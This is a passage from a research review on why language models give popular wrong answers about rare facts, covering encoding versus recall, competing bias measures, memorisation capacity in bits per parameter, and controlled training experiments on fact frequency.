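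The passage before the answer may help a model guess it. Gemini's instructions for choosing facts ruled out some easy cases, such as naming South Africa as the country where Johannesburg is. But they rated "tennis player" as an excellent answer to follow the statement that Liam Tarquin Broady is a British professional, which a model could guess without ever having encountered Broady. Later checks removed almost two thirds of the candidates, so the final set may contain few facts that are this easy to guess.

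Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14.3% of the facts, which shows that a weak model can seldom guess the answer from the passages. A stronger model can guess better from the same clues, though, so some of the apparent improvement in encoding may come from better guessing. Guessing would also make the encoding gap between popular and rare facts look smaller, because it adds most to the encoding rate where a model has stored the fewest facts. Testing a model on passages about events after its training would show how often it can guess correctly.

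The difference between the two definitions may matter more. A model needs to pass only one of two tests to encode a fact, but it must pass four to know it. Suppose that a model passes any one question with a probability of 95% for popular facts and 85% for rare ones, whether or not it has a passage, and that the results are independent. Then

encoded: 1 − 0.05² = 99.8% of popular facts, 1 − 0.15² = 97.8% of rare facts

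known: 0.95⁴ = 81% of popular facts, 0.85⁴ = 52% of rare facts

In this example, the encoding gap is two points and the knowledge gap is 29, even though the passage makes no difference. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the real distortion must be smaller. When the researchers varied the pass mark, they still found that the strongest models encoded nearly all the facts and often failed to recall them, but varying the mark doesn't remove the imbalance between one pass and four. The benchmark already contains the direct question with and without its passage, so a cleaner test would compare those two versions separately for popular and rare facts.

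The rare facts in this study are also not very rare. The bottom fifth contains the least viewed of the sampled articles, and each had an opening of at least 50 words. Developers often repeat Wikipedia text in training, as Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, so a model may have seen even an obscure article several times. GPT-5.5 answered only 20% of the questions in Li's hardest tier. Those facts could be missing or hard to recall, and an encoding rate of 94.5% on little-read Wikipedia articles doesn't show which. Calderon and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend beyond Wikipedia.

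Page views measure how many people read an article, not how often the training text states a fact. The researchers call them an imperfect proxy and expect a direct count to show stronger trends. That may be true of the recall gap, but a direct count could also widen the encoding gap, and their argument depends on the difference between the two gaps.

### Which answer appears when recall fails

A recall failure is a frequency-driven error only if the wrong answer is more common than the right one. Calderon and colleagues do not report whether it was. The king of Nepal is a counterexample, since Birendra, who reigned until 2001, is much better known than Jitari Malla. Comparing the popularity of the right and wrong answers, as Kang and Choi did for GPT-J, would show how many recall failures meet this condition.

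Pan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They searched for pairs of web pages that disagree about a fact, using pages that a quality filter had rejected, and kept 1,094 questions for which they found independent support for both accounts. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and another gives it as 27 August. The researchers then tested whether 32 models could produce both accounts from memory.

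The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions and only one for 45.3%. Models were more likely to give only one when the two accounts had very different numbers of supporting documents. Answers tended to be more complete when more documents supported the less common account. The document counts come from a public collection, not the models' own training text, so these are correlations with an approximate measure of frequency.

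Larger models gave more complete answers. Between two billion and 397 billion parameters, the share of questions for which Qwen3.5 gave both accounts rose from 1.7% to 32.3%, and the share with a failed answer fell from 81.4% to 8.5%. The share with only one account also rose, from 17.0% to 59.2%. As with recall failures in Gemma 3, this increase partly reflects improvement, because the smallest model rarely gave either account. Among answers with at least one account and no errors, the proportion with both rose from 9% to 35%.

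Reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers from about 31% to 45%, so the model had probably stored many of the accounts that it left out when it answered without reasoning. Reasoning slightly lowered the share for the Qwen3.5 models with two billion and four billion parameters. In two cases that the researchers examined, a model treated one account as the consensus and dropped the other while reasoning.

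This resembles a common answer displacing a rare one, but it isn't the same as a factual error. Pan and colleagues count both accounts as valid answers, even though a person can't have two birth dates. A model that gives only the better-supported date may be giving the better answer.

### Consequences for the other views

When a model has stored a fact but fails to recall it, the problem is recall rather than coverage, and making room for more facts won't by itself fix the error. This is consistent with the finding that larger models answer more questions about rare facts correctly. They may encode more of the facts, recall more of what they have encoded, or do both, as the Gemma 3 models did. Smith and colleagues measured only final answers, as did Li, so their results can't distinguish better encoding from better recall.

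The recall view is also compatible with overshadowing, which can occur when a model produces a stored common fact instead of a stored rare one. Zhang and colleagues' decoding method, CoDA, likewise recovered rare answers without further training. Reasoning reduced Gemini 3 Pro's recall gap from about 21 points to 12.5 with the same parameters and training text, which is evidence against treating the bias as a fixed property of a trained model.

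With the default settings used in the test, reasoning reduced the bias but left 12.5 points of it. The strongest models recalled 10% to 20% of the facts only when they reasoned first, so turning reasoning off to get a faster or cheaper answer will cause more failures, especially on rare facts.

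## How the choice of measure changes the answer

Gemini 3 Pro's remaining 12.5-point gap is a popularity gap, meaning accuracy on common facts minus accuracy on rare ones. Other studies measure bias differently, and their measures can move in opposite directions as models grow. Two researchers could therefore test the same models on the same questions and correctly report opposite trends in bias.

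### Four meanings of "more biased"

| Measure | Calculation | Main studies that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on rare facts | right answers ÷ rare questions | Kandpal and colleagues; Smith and colleagues; Li |
| Popularity gap | accuracy on common facts − accuracy on rare facts | Calderon and colleagues |
| Popular share of errors | wrong answers that are more common than the right one ÷ all wrong answers | Kang and Choi, for GPT-J only |
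| Relative hallucination rate | how often the model gives the common answer to the rare question ÷ how often it gives it to the common question | Zhang and colleagues |

Kang and Choi base their claim about scale on a measure close to the popularity gap. They found that accuracy fell as the right answer's share fell, at every model size.

In Memo Trap, the test of altered sayings, the model chooses between the right ending and the familiar one, so every error is a popular error, and any fall in accuracy is an equal rise in popular errors. An open question allows many other wrong answers, so accuracy and the rate of popular errors can change independently.

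### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a small model and a large model each answer 100 questions about rare facts, and every question has a wrong answer that is more common than the right one.

| Per 100 rare questions | Small model | Large model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right answer | 20 | 35 |
| Popular wrong answer | 40 | 55 |
| Another wrong answer | 40 | 10 |
| All errors | 80 | 65 |
| Popular share of errors | 50% | 85% |

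The large model gets more questions right and makes fewer errors, but it also gives the popular wrong answer more often. This could happen if the small model often gives answers that make little sense, while the large one has learned which answers are plausible. So Li's finding that larger open models give fewer wrong answers overall is compatible with an increase in frequency-driven errors.

The totals don't show whether the large model got worse on any particular question. It may have kept all 20 of the small model's right answers and added 15 more. Or it may have given the popular wrong answer to ten of the questions the small model got right, and correctly answered 25 that the small model got wrong.

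The popularity gap and the relative hallucination rate also depend on how well each model answers the matching common questions. Here are two possibilities, with the same answers to the rare questions as before:

| Common questions answered correctly, small → large | Popularity gap in points | Relative hallucination rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% → 95% | 30 → 60 | 80% → 58% |
| 90% → 90% | 70 → 55 | 44% → 61% |

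If the large model recalls many more common facts than the small one, the gap doubles and the relative rate falls. If both models recall common facts equally well, the gap narrows and the relative rate rises. In both cases, the conclusion about the effect of size depends on which measure is used.

Dividing by recall of the common fact is useful because a model that never learned the fact will rarely give it as a wrong answer elsewhere. Without the division, a model that had learned nothing would look unbiased. But dividing by a low recall rate can also make a small model look more biased than a large one, even when the large one gives the common fact as a wrong answer more often.

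This may have made little difference in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. After 40 passes over the training examples, most of their models had probably learned nearly all the common statements. The paper's tables of results by model give only the ratio, so readers can't check this. If the larger models recalled more of the common statements, the number of popular wrong answers rose faster with size than the published rates suggest.

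### A gap that widens and then narrows

The formula that Smith and colleagues fitted to scholarly references shows how much the choice of measure matters even when the results stay the same. The table applies their published coefficients to a common topic, climate change (about 1,200,000 works), and a rare one, preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works). The paper doesn't report these comparisons. The last column divides the rare topic's shortfall from a perfect score by the common topic's. The gaps and ratios come from unrounded values.

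| Parameters | Quality, common topic | Quality, rare topic | Gap | Common quality ÷ rare quality | Rare shortfall ÷ common shortfall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 billion | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 1.6 | 5.0 |

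Quality rises on both topics at every step. The gap between them widens until about 210 billion parameters, where it reaches 0.48, and then narrows. Larger models seem to treat the topics more equally when judged by the ratio of the two quality scores, which falls throughout, but less equally when judged by the ratio of the shortfalls, which rises throughout.

A further measure doesn't change at all. The odds of a score *q* are *q*/(1 − *q*), and under this formula the odds for the common topic are always 8.2 times those for the rare one:

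e^(0.46 × (log₁₀ 1,200,000 − log₁₀ 32)) ≈ 8.2

The number of parameters cancels out because the formula adds the effects of size and frequency before applying the S-shaped curve. A researcher who compared odds would therefore conclude that scale leaves the bias unchanged, as Kang and Choi argue, although the same formula supports the coverage view.

The model size at which the gap peaks also depends on the scoring. In a second analysis, Smith and colleagues scored only whether the model had recalled the exact title of a real paper. With the coefficients from that analysis, the gap peaks at about 90 billion parameters instead of 210 billion.

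In the largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the gap doesn't narrow as predicted. The model scores 0.90 and 0.43 on these topics, a gap of 0.47, while the formula predicts 0.35. This is weak evidence against the formula, since each score comes from no more than ten references and mixture-of-experts models tend to score below its predictions.

Over all 24 topics, however, the rank correlation between DeepSeek V4 Pro's quality and the number of works was only 0.02, compared with a median of 0.55 for the 38 models. Smith and colleagues suggest that nearly all its references were correct whatever the topic, but it scored only 0.43 on one topic. A low score on one topic out of 24 has little effect on a rank correlation, so the model seems almost unbiased by that measure even though it has a large gap by another.

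With these coefficients, a model with about 33 trillion parameters would reach 0.90 on the rare topic, and the gap would shrink to 0.09, close to the gap for a model with one billion parameters. A small gap can therefore mean that a model knows almost nothing about either topic or almost everything about both.

### Gender errors in larger models

In *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022) found that larger models made fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors were of one type. They compared different sizes of RoBERTa, DeBERTa and T5, three families of older language models. The largest model had about three billion parameters.

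The test, Winogender, consists of pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun. In one sentence, an engineer tells a client that "she would need more time" to finish a project, and the model has to work out that "she" is the engineer. A model makes a gender error if it succeeds with one pronoun and fails with the other. The error is stereotypical if the model fails where the pronoun goes against US employment statistics, as "she" does for an engineer.

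Within each family, the larger models were more accurate and made fewer gender errors. But stereotypical errors made up a growing share of all the errors that remained:

| Family | Stereotypical share of errors, smallest to largest model | Anti-stereotypical share |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 17%, 29%, 41% | 3%, 3%, 0% |
| RoBERTa | 11%, 21% | 6%, 1% |
| T5 | 9%, 15%, 16% | 7%, 5%, 1% |

The two columns together give the share of errors that depend on gender. For DeBERTa, this share rose from 20% to 41% even though the number of gender errors fell, because other errors fell faster. The total number of errors must therefore have fallen by more than half. For T5, the share rose from 16% to 20%, then fell to 17%. These percentages don't show whether the number of stereotypical errors rose or fell.

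Tal and colleagues also gave RoBERTa and T5 a sentence that gave only a person's occupation, with the pronoun left blank. The larger models leaned more strongly towards the stereotypical pronoun. Neither pronoun is wrong, because the sentence doesn't indicate the person's gender. A larger model could therefore lean more towards the stereotype in this test and still be better at choosing the other pronoun when the sentence contains evidence for it.

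The paper concludes that larger models behave in a more biased way. The share of errors and the lean in the short sentences support this, but someone who cares about how many gender errors a user will see could conclude the opposite. The study also bases its stereotypes on employment statistics, not on counts of training text, so it offers a parallel to frequency-driven errors but doesn't test them directly.

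### Popular wrong answers to open questions

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, come closer to a direct test. They asked models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born, then checked how often a wrong answer was more popular than the right one. They measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia pages in different languages linked to each person or city.

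The table gives their results for three sizes of Qwen2.5. The last column is the error rate multiplied by the popular share. It is approximate because the two published figures may not cover exactly the same questions.

| Question | Parameters | Right | Popular share of errors | Popular errors per 100 questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Film director | 7B | 21.0% | 56.1% | 44 |
| | 14B | 46.9% | 47.8% | 25 |
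| | 32B | 43.7% | 55.1% | 31 |
| Song performer | 7B | 11.7% | 59.6% | 53 |
| | 14B | 24.7% | 43.7% | 33 |
| | 32B | 18.5% | 51.6% | 42 |
| Player's birthplace | 7B | 4.2% | 73.1% | 70 |
| | 14B | 7.4% | 78.8% | 73 |
| | 32B | 7.8% | 79.4% | 73 |

For films and songs, the results showed no steady trend with model size. The 14-billion-parameter model had the highest accuracy and the fewest popular errors, and the largest model fell between the other two. On birthplaces, accuracy and popular errors both rose slightly with size, as in the invented example, but Ni and colleagues left these models out of most of their basketball analysis because the models got so few questions right.

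A popular share near 50% is also weak evidence of bias. If a model picked its wrong directors at random from the directors of all the films, about half would be more popular than the right one. The birthplace results are clearly above 50%. A model that doesn't know where a player was born seems to name a big city, and only 13% of ChatGPT's wrong birthplaces were distinct answers.

The definition of "popular" affects the result even more than the size of the model does. When Ni and colleagues instead counted errors in which the wrong director shared more Wikipedia articles with the film than the right one did, the share fell to about 5% of errors for all three models. In more than half of the errors on films, the wrong director shared no article with the film. The models may have favored famous names, but few of their errors can come from a strong link between the film and the wrong person,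 the kind of error Kang and Choi studied in GPT-J.

The two definitions give opposite trends for the models' confidence in their wrong answers on films. The correlation between this confidence and the number of shared articles rose slightly with model size, from 0.20 to 0.23, while the correlation between confidence and the popularity of the answer itself fell from 0.31 to 0.24. Ni and colleagues conclude that scaling doesn't reduce excess confidence in popular wrong answers, but only the first correlation supports that.

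### Popular wrong answers in multiple-choice tests

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested 22 open models on 12,210 multiple-choice questions. They changed only the three wrong options in each question and measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. They report that larger models are more accurate but no less biased toward popular options.

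The results for Qwen2.5 depend on the measure. On the largest set of questions, with wrong options chosen at random, accuracy rose from 39.5% at 0.5 billion parameters to 59.4% at 32 billion, and the share of choices from the more popular half of the options fell from 45.2% to 38.8%. But the correlation between being right and choosing a popular option stayed at about −0.3.

The paper puts more weight on a version in which every wrong option is more popular than the right one. Here the correlation stayed strongly negative at every size, but it would do so for any model. Choosing correctly always means choosing the least popular option, so even random choices would produce a negative correlation. If all the right choices are less popular than all the wrong ones, and no two popularity scores are equal, the rank correlation ρ depends only on the accuracy *p*:

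ρ = −√(3*p*(1 − *p*))

For random choices among four options, this gives −0.75. For the largest Qwen2.5 model, which got 65.5% right, it gives −0.82, the same as the measured value. For the smallest, which got 44.4% right, it gives −0.86, compared with a measured value of −0.91. Many options tie at the maximum popularity score, which can make the correlation more negative. The correlation therefore adds little information about bias beyond what accuracy already provides.

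The share of errors that go to a more popular option has the same problem. Abdallah and colleagues report a share of 99.8%, even on questions that the models had answered correctly without options, but the design offered no other kind of wrong answer.

Comparing accuracy between versions is more informative, because only the wrong options change. Making the wrong options more popular did not reduce average accuracy across all models and question sets, which was 42.5% with random wrong options, 43.8% with more popular ones and 43.3% with less popular ones. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous names may be easier to rule out because they have little to do with the question. This could hide a real tendency to choose popular answers. The version with less popular options is also a weak comparison, since it used random ones whenever the researchers couldn't find enough less popular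 ones.

About 29% of the errors in the version with popular options were on questions that the same model answered correctly in the version with less popular ones. The paper takes this as evidence that popularity caused those errors. However, average accuracy was nearly equal in the two versions, so the models must have answered about as many other questions correctly only when the options were popular.

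The paper also reports that the bias persists in larger commercial models, but some of those figures can't be right. When the wrong options were popular, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reportedly chose the right answer 58.7% of the time and one of the two most popular options 50.5% of the time. These choices can't overlap, because the right answer is the least popular of the four options, but the percentages add up to 109.2%. The paper's text also says that Qwen2.5 chose popular options more than 55% of the time at every size, but its detailed results on the largest question set fall from 53.4% to 33.3%.

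### A measurement that would settle the point

The most useful figure would be the number of popular wrong answers per 100 rare questions, at several sizes of one model family. The models would need to share a training text that researchers can search, as the Pythia models do. For each open-ended question, the researchers would count how often the right answer and each model's wrong answer appear in that text, both alone and with the subject. They would then sort the responses into four groups: right answers, wrong answers that are more frequent in the text than the right answer, other wrong answers, and refusals to answer.

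Publishing those counts, along with recall of matching common facts, would let anyone calculate all four measures. The researchers would also need to estimate a baseline for how often a randomly chosen plausible answer would be more frequent than the right one.

They should also compare the answers to each question across model sizes. If larger models give popular wrong answers more often, and some of these replace answers that a smaller model got right, that would be strong evidence for Zhang and colleagues' claim that size makes overshadowing worse. If popular errors become less frequent but other errors decline faster, larger models would make fewer frequency-driven errors even though popular errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

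## Whether parameters, data or repetition limit rare facts

Counting a model's wrong answers doesn't explain why it lacks the right ones. The coverage view blames most frequency-driven errors on gaps in what the model has learned, but a gap can have three causes:

- **Absence.** The training text never stated the fact.
- **Too few mentions.** The text stated the fact, but not often enough for the model to learn it.
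- **Lack of room.** The text stated the fact often, but the model used its limited capacity for something else.

A model may get a rare fact wrong because the fact is missing from its training data, appears there too few times, or exceeds what the model has the capacity to store. New text can fix the first problem, repetition the second, and extra parameters the third. Comparisons of published models, such as the one by Li, can't separate these causes because nobody outside the developers knows how often each fact appeared in training, while researchers who train their own models on controlled facts do know.

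### How much a model can store

Researchers measure stored knowledge in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one city out of 200 equally likely ones takes log₂ 200 bits, or about 7.6.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models with one million to 500 million parameters on short biographies of up to ten million invented people. Each person had a gender, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, which together come to 47.6 bits. The researchers used the probabilities a model gave to the right names and attributes to calculate the minimum information it must have stored.

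When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about two bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could store the facts about roughly 42 million such people, not counting their names. When each fact appeared 100 times, the models stored about one bit per parameter.

The result held for several model designs. A mixture-of-experts model that used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token stored just 1.3 times less knowledge than an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters. This fits Li's finding that total parameters predict factual accuracy better than the number used per token.

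Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on strings of random tokens instead of facts. These strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. As the researchers added strings, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off, at an average of 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.8 with 32-bit numbers. They call this a lower bound, because training may not find the best possible parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and another family of small models, and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

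The constant therefore depends on the data, the model and the training. All three studies found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to parameter count, but none of these measurements used a model with more than 500 million parameters.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with seven billion parameters, storing two bits per parameter, could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. But training text includes much more than that. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with eight billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At two bits per parameter, it has about one bit of storage for every 940 tokens, and it also has to store grammar, style and everything else that helps it predict text.

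### Which facts a full model keeps

Suppose a training text contains 1,000 facts and each has 1,024 equally likely answers, so storing a fact takes ten bits. The facts follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, so the tenth most common appears a tenth as often as the first. A model with 1,000 bits can store 100 facts.

Each time the text mentions a fact the model hasn't stored, the model has to guess, which costs it ten bits of loss. A stored fact costs nothing. The loss therefore depends on how many of the *mentions* the model's stored facts cover:

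| What the model stores | Share of mentions covered | Average loss per mention, in bits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0% | 10.0 |
| The 100 rarest facts | 1.4% | 9.9 |
| The 100 most common facts | 69% | 3.1 |
| The 200 most common facts | 79% | 2.1 |

Every fact takes up the same amount of space, so the model lowers its loss most by storing the 100 most common ones. If its capacity doubles, it should add facts 101 to 200. Accuracy on those facts would rise from chance to 100%, while accuracy on the remaining 800 would not improve.

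The smaller model can omit a fact even if it appears many times. If the text contains a million mentions in total, fact 101 appears about 1,300 times, and the smaller model still omits it. A second pass over the text doesn't change the relative frequencies, so the best use of the 1,000 bits stays the same.

Some answers are more common than others in real text, so a model lowers its loss on facts it has not stored by favouring common answers. If a model wrongly gives a common answer because it lacks the capacity to store the fact, a model large enough to store it should not make that error.

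*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* tests this order of learning with invented people whose frequencies follow a similar law. The researchers sorted the facts into four groups by frequency and trained models of different sizes. Small models reduced their loss only on the most common group, and larger models learned more of the rarer groups. For each size, accuracy dropped sharply below a certain frequency, as the theory predicts.

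### Training on a database of facts

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) controlled how often each fact appeared by training models directly on Google's Knowledge Graph, a database in which each entry links a subject to an object through a relation. Each entry appeared once per pass through the data. The researchers then gave each model a subject and a relation, and counted its answer as wrong if it never appeared with that pair in the training data.

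The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters, excluding token embeddings. The smaller dataset had about 6.5 million entries, and the larger had ten times as many. The researchers trained the models for up to 200 passes over the smaller dataset and 20 over the larger.

On a fixed dataset, larger models and models trained for longer generally gave fewer wrong answers. Models needed 20 or more passes over the data to get close to the lowest error rate for their size. But at the same size and number of passes, models trained on the larger dataset made more errors on the facts they had seen.

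The capacity estimates help explain these results. At two bits per parameter, the smallest model had about one bit for each entry in the smaller dataset, which is too little to store a birth date or a song title. The largest had about 500 bits per entry, which should have been plenty, but it too needed many passes through the data. Both size and repetition therefore limited what the models learned, at different points in the range of model sizes.

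Even after the longest training on the smaller dataset, the largest model gave wrong answers to about 5% of the questions about facts it had seen. The rate fell to about 1.5% when the program always picked the most probable token, so much of the error came from random sampling instead of missing knowledge. However, always picking the most probable token also made the model produce fewer of the valid answers to questions with several, such as who wrote a paper.

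Every model was wrong at least half the time on entries held out of training. Making a model larger or repeating its data more often cannot teach it a song title that is missing from that data. Longer training eventually made errors on the held-out entries more common.

Adding data hurt performance in this experiment because every new entry was a new fact to store. Hron and colleagues suggest that ordinary text is different because new documents often repeat old facts. Adding data can therefore give a model more examples of the same facts or more facts to fit into the same capacity. The experiment gives little evidence about which facts a model fails to store when capacity is short, because every entry appeared equally often.

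### How many passes a fact needs

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of model size and repetition together in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*. They trained models of up to 500 million parameters from scratch on facts from a table of ten million real companies, such as each company's founding date and legal representative. They defined a model's capacity as the largest set of facts on which it could reach 95% accuracy.

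Capacity rose in proportion to model size. It also rose with the number of passes, but with smaller and smaller gains:

capacity = C* − a × e^(−b × passes)

Here C* is the most the model can hold however long it trains, and *a* and *b* are constants the researchers fitted. Below about 35 passes, the models could accurately memorise almost nothing. Gains levelled off at about 1,000 passes. To check that C* was a real limit, the researchers gave a model 10% more facts than C*, and it failed to reach the required accuracy even after 3,000 passes. More repetition therefore helps a model memorise more facts until it reaches C*, and only a larger model can hold more than that.

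From further experiments on Wikidata, a public database, the researchers estimate that a model would need a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data to memorise all of the database's roughly 15 billion facts. They extrapolated this from models with at most half a billion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it has to use them for everything in its training text, not just Wikidata's facts.

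Lu and colleagues also found that a model can lose facts it has already learned. A model trained only on book authors memorised 76.1% of them. When training continued with company longitudes instead, its accuracy on authors fell to zero. Developers normally mix topics throughout pretraining, which should make such losses less severe, but a model could still lose a rare fact that appears only early in training.

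The wording of the repetitions also matters. These models were trained and tested on the same wording. Allen-Zhu and Li compared 1,000 repetitions of one fixed biography with 1,000 differently worded biographies of the same person. Models stored slightly less with the fixed version, and the same researchers had found in earlier work that almost none of this knowledge was available when a question used other words. Extra passes over identical text may therefore lead a model to encode a fact it still can't recall.

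### When 3,000 mentions are not enough

Lu's and Hron's models were trained only on facts. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues trained models with the Pythia design on a mix of invented biographies and ordinary web text. They varied the share of training tokens that came from the biographies.

As the share of biographies in the mixture rose, the models went abruptly from learning almost nothing to learning a lot. With biographies of 320,000 people, a model with 70 million parameters had near-zero accuracy at shares of 25% or less and began to improve steadily above 30%. With 1.28 million people, a model with 410 million parameters stayed near zero at a share of 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Increasing model size at a fixed share produced a similar jump.

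A low share also means fewer mentions, so the researchers trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times longer with a share of 20%. Accuracy remained near zero, even though each biography then appeared about 3,000 times, three times as often as in the experiment that gave two bits per parameter.

At shares above 40%, halving the share of biographies in the training data roughly doubled the training needed to reach a given accuracy, as would be expected if only the number of mentions mattered. Below 40%, the training time rose much faster, and at the lowest shares it seemed to grow at least exponentially as the share shrank.

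The model had enough capacity to store the biographies. At about 47 bits per person, they contain about 15 million bits, and 70 million parameters could hold about 140 million. Gu and colleagues argue that the capacity was better used for web text, because one more bit used for web text reduced the total loss by more than one more bit used for biographies.

Their theory makes this precise. Suppose that a model with capacity *M* can reduce its loss on web text to C + A/M^α, where C, A and α are constants. One extra bit of capacity then lowers that loss by about αA/M^(α+1). Spending the bit on a fact lowers the loss by *f*, the fact's share of the training text. Leaving aside a correction for the proportion of web text, the model should store the fact only if

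f > αA / M^(α+1)

The right-hand side falls as *M* grows, because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in the web text. Rarer facts then become worth storing.

To test the formula, the researchers made some of 10,000 invented people appear far more often than others in the training data, then found the lowest frequency at which models of each size still answered 80% of questions correctly. They estimated α as 0.283 from the loss on web text, so this threshold should have fallen in proportion to 1/M^1.283. It fell in proportion to 1/M^1.152, which means that a model with ten times as many parameters can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. The minimum popularity at which Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models could answer real questions also tended to fall with size, although that test used page views as a proxy for frequency.

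The surrounding text can matter as much as the number of mentions. Allen-Zhu and Li kept each useful fact at 100 mentions and filled seven eighths of the training text with biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. The models stored 20 times less useful knowledge than without the extra text. When the extra text repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, the models stored as much useful knowledge as without it. Putting a marker similar to a website's name at the start of each useful biography reduced the loss from 20-fold to twofold.

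The number of mentions a model needs to learn a fact therefore depends on the model's size and the rest of its training data. A hundred mentions help in one training mixture but barely help in another, and even 3,000 can be too few if the model is small and the other text is more useful for prediction.

This can make removing facts worthwhile. When Gu and colleagues removed half of the 1.28 million people from the training data and mentioned the rest twice as often, the accuracy of a 410-million-parameter model rose from near zero to 37.5%. In a separate experiment on real Wikipedia biographies, they added short entries that listed only a name, birth date and occupation, keeping the total share of biographies constant. When these entries added 30% to the length of the biographies, the model learned 20 times as many facts.

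### When the model and its training text both grow

Laboratories usually enlarge models and training text together. Under a well-known rule for using compute efficiently, both grow in the same proportion. The larger model has more room to store facts, but the added text also contains new rare facts for it to learn.

For a rough comparison of the two effects, suppose that a text states a million facts, that the model has learned 100,000 of them, and that the facts' frequencies follow Zipf's law with the exponent of 1.23 that Smith and colleagues measured for scholarly topics. Doubling the text would then raise the number of different facts in it by about 76%. Doubling the parameters would raise the number of learned facts by about 91% if the frequency threshold fell as fast as it did for the invented people.

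| Change | Facts in the text | Facts learned | Facts in the text but not learned | Share learned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 900,000 | 10% |
| Double the text | 1,757,000 | 100,000 | 1,657,000 | 6% |
| Double the parameters | 1,000,000 | 191,000 | 809,000 | 19% |
| Double both | 1,757,000 | 191,000 | 1,566,000 | 11% |

When both double, the model learns 91,000 more facts, but the text contains 757,000 more. The number of facts in the text that the model has not learned grows by about three quarters, even though the share it has learned rises slightly.

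The exact figures aren't reliable, because they apply a threshold from tests with small models and invented people to real text. They also assume that only a fact's share of the text matters. If some facts had too few mentions before, doubling the text would also help the model learn them.

The calculation shows why apparent progress can depend on the test. The larger model would do much better on a fixed set of questions, as larger models did in Li's test. It would barely improve on questions drawn evenly from everything in its own training text. Neither result would show how often its wrong answers were more common than the right ones, and these training experiments did not report that either.

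### An experiment to separate the three causes

To separate the causes, researchers must vary model size and the number of times a fact appears independently during pretraining. The experiment with 10,000 people who appear at unequal frequencies comes close, since it includes many frequencies and several model sizes. But within any one training run, a fact with more mentions also makes up a larger share of the text, so the effects of count and share can't be separated.

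To separate the effects of parameters, data and repetition, researchers could insert a small number of invented facts into ordinary web text and train several sizes of one model family on it. They would leave some invented facts out and include others 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 times, worded differently each time. They would train each model size in a short run and in a run ten times longer. They could then compare facts mentioned 100 times in the short run with facts mentioned 1,000 times in the long run, which make up the same share of the training text. They could also compare them with facts mentioned 100 times in the long run, where the count is the same but the share is smaller.

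| Comparison | Expected result if mentions are too few | Expected result if the model lacks room |
|---|---|---|
| Same share, ten times as many mentions | The model learns more facts | Little change |
| Same number of mentions, one tenth of the share | Little change | The model learns fewer facts |
| Same text, larger model | Little change | The model learns rarer facts |

The last comparison would not be enough, because a larger model might also need fewer mentions to learn a fact. Accuracy on the facts that never appeared would show how often each model could guess correctly, and how much of any improvement with size came from better guessing.

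Some of the invented facts should also have a tempting wrong answer, such as a city that the text often links to people with the same surname. The researchers would record how often each model gave that answer, and would test each fact in its original passage and in a separate question. If the tempting answer disappears once the model is large enough to learn the fact, the smaller models probably made the error because they had too few parameters to store it. If a model can complete the fact in its original passage but still gives the tempting answer to the question, it has learned the fact but failed to recall it.

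## Whether likelihood training itself fixes the bias

More parameters or more mentions will help only if training pushes the model towards the rare answer. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found overshadowing in every model and task they tested, and suggested that it is "a fundamental property of autoregressive language models", which predict each token from the tokens before it. If they are right, no increase in parameters or data would remove the bias.

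"Autoregressive" is probably too narrow a description of the cause. Elazar and colleagues measured a similar bias towards words that often appear together in BERT, which predicts a missing word from the text on both sides. Predicting one token at a time also doesn't change the objective, because the log-probability of a document is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Likelihood training itself is a more plausible cause, and part of that claim can be checked with simple mathematics.

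### The lowest possible loss

Suppose that the training text contains *m* examples of a common statement and one of a rare statement, and that each question includes the token that tells them apart. Let p_a be the probability that the model gives the right answer to the common question, and p_b the same for the rare one. The loss on the answers is

loss = −*m* log p_a − log p_b

The two questions differ, so the model can set the two probabilities separately. The loss reaches its minimum of zero when both equal 1. A model at that minimum always gives the rare answer to the rare question, however large *m* is.

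A model that ignores the distinguishing token has only one probability to set. If it gives the common answer with probability *q* whichever question it gets, then

loss = −*m* log *q* − log(1 − *q*)

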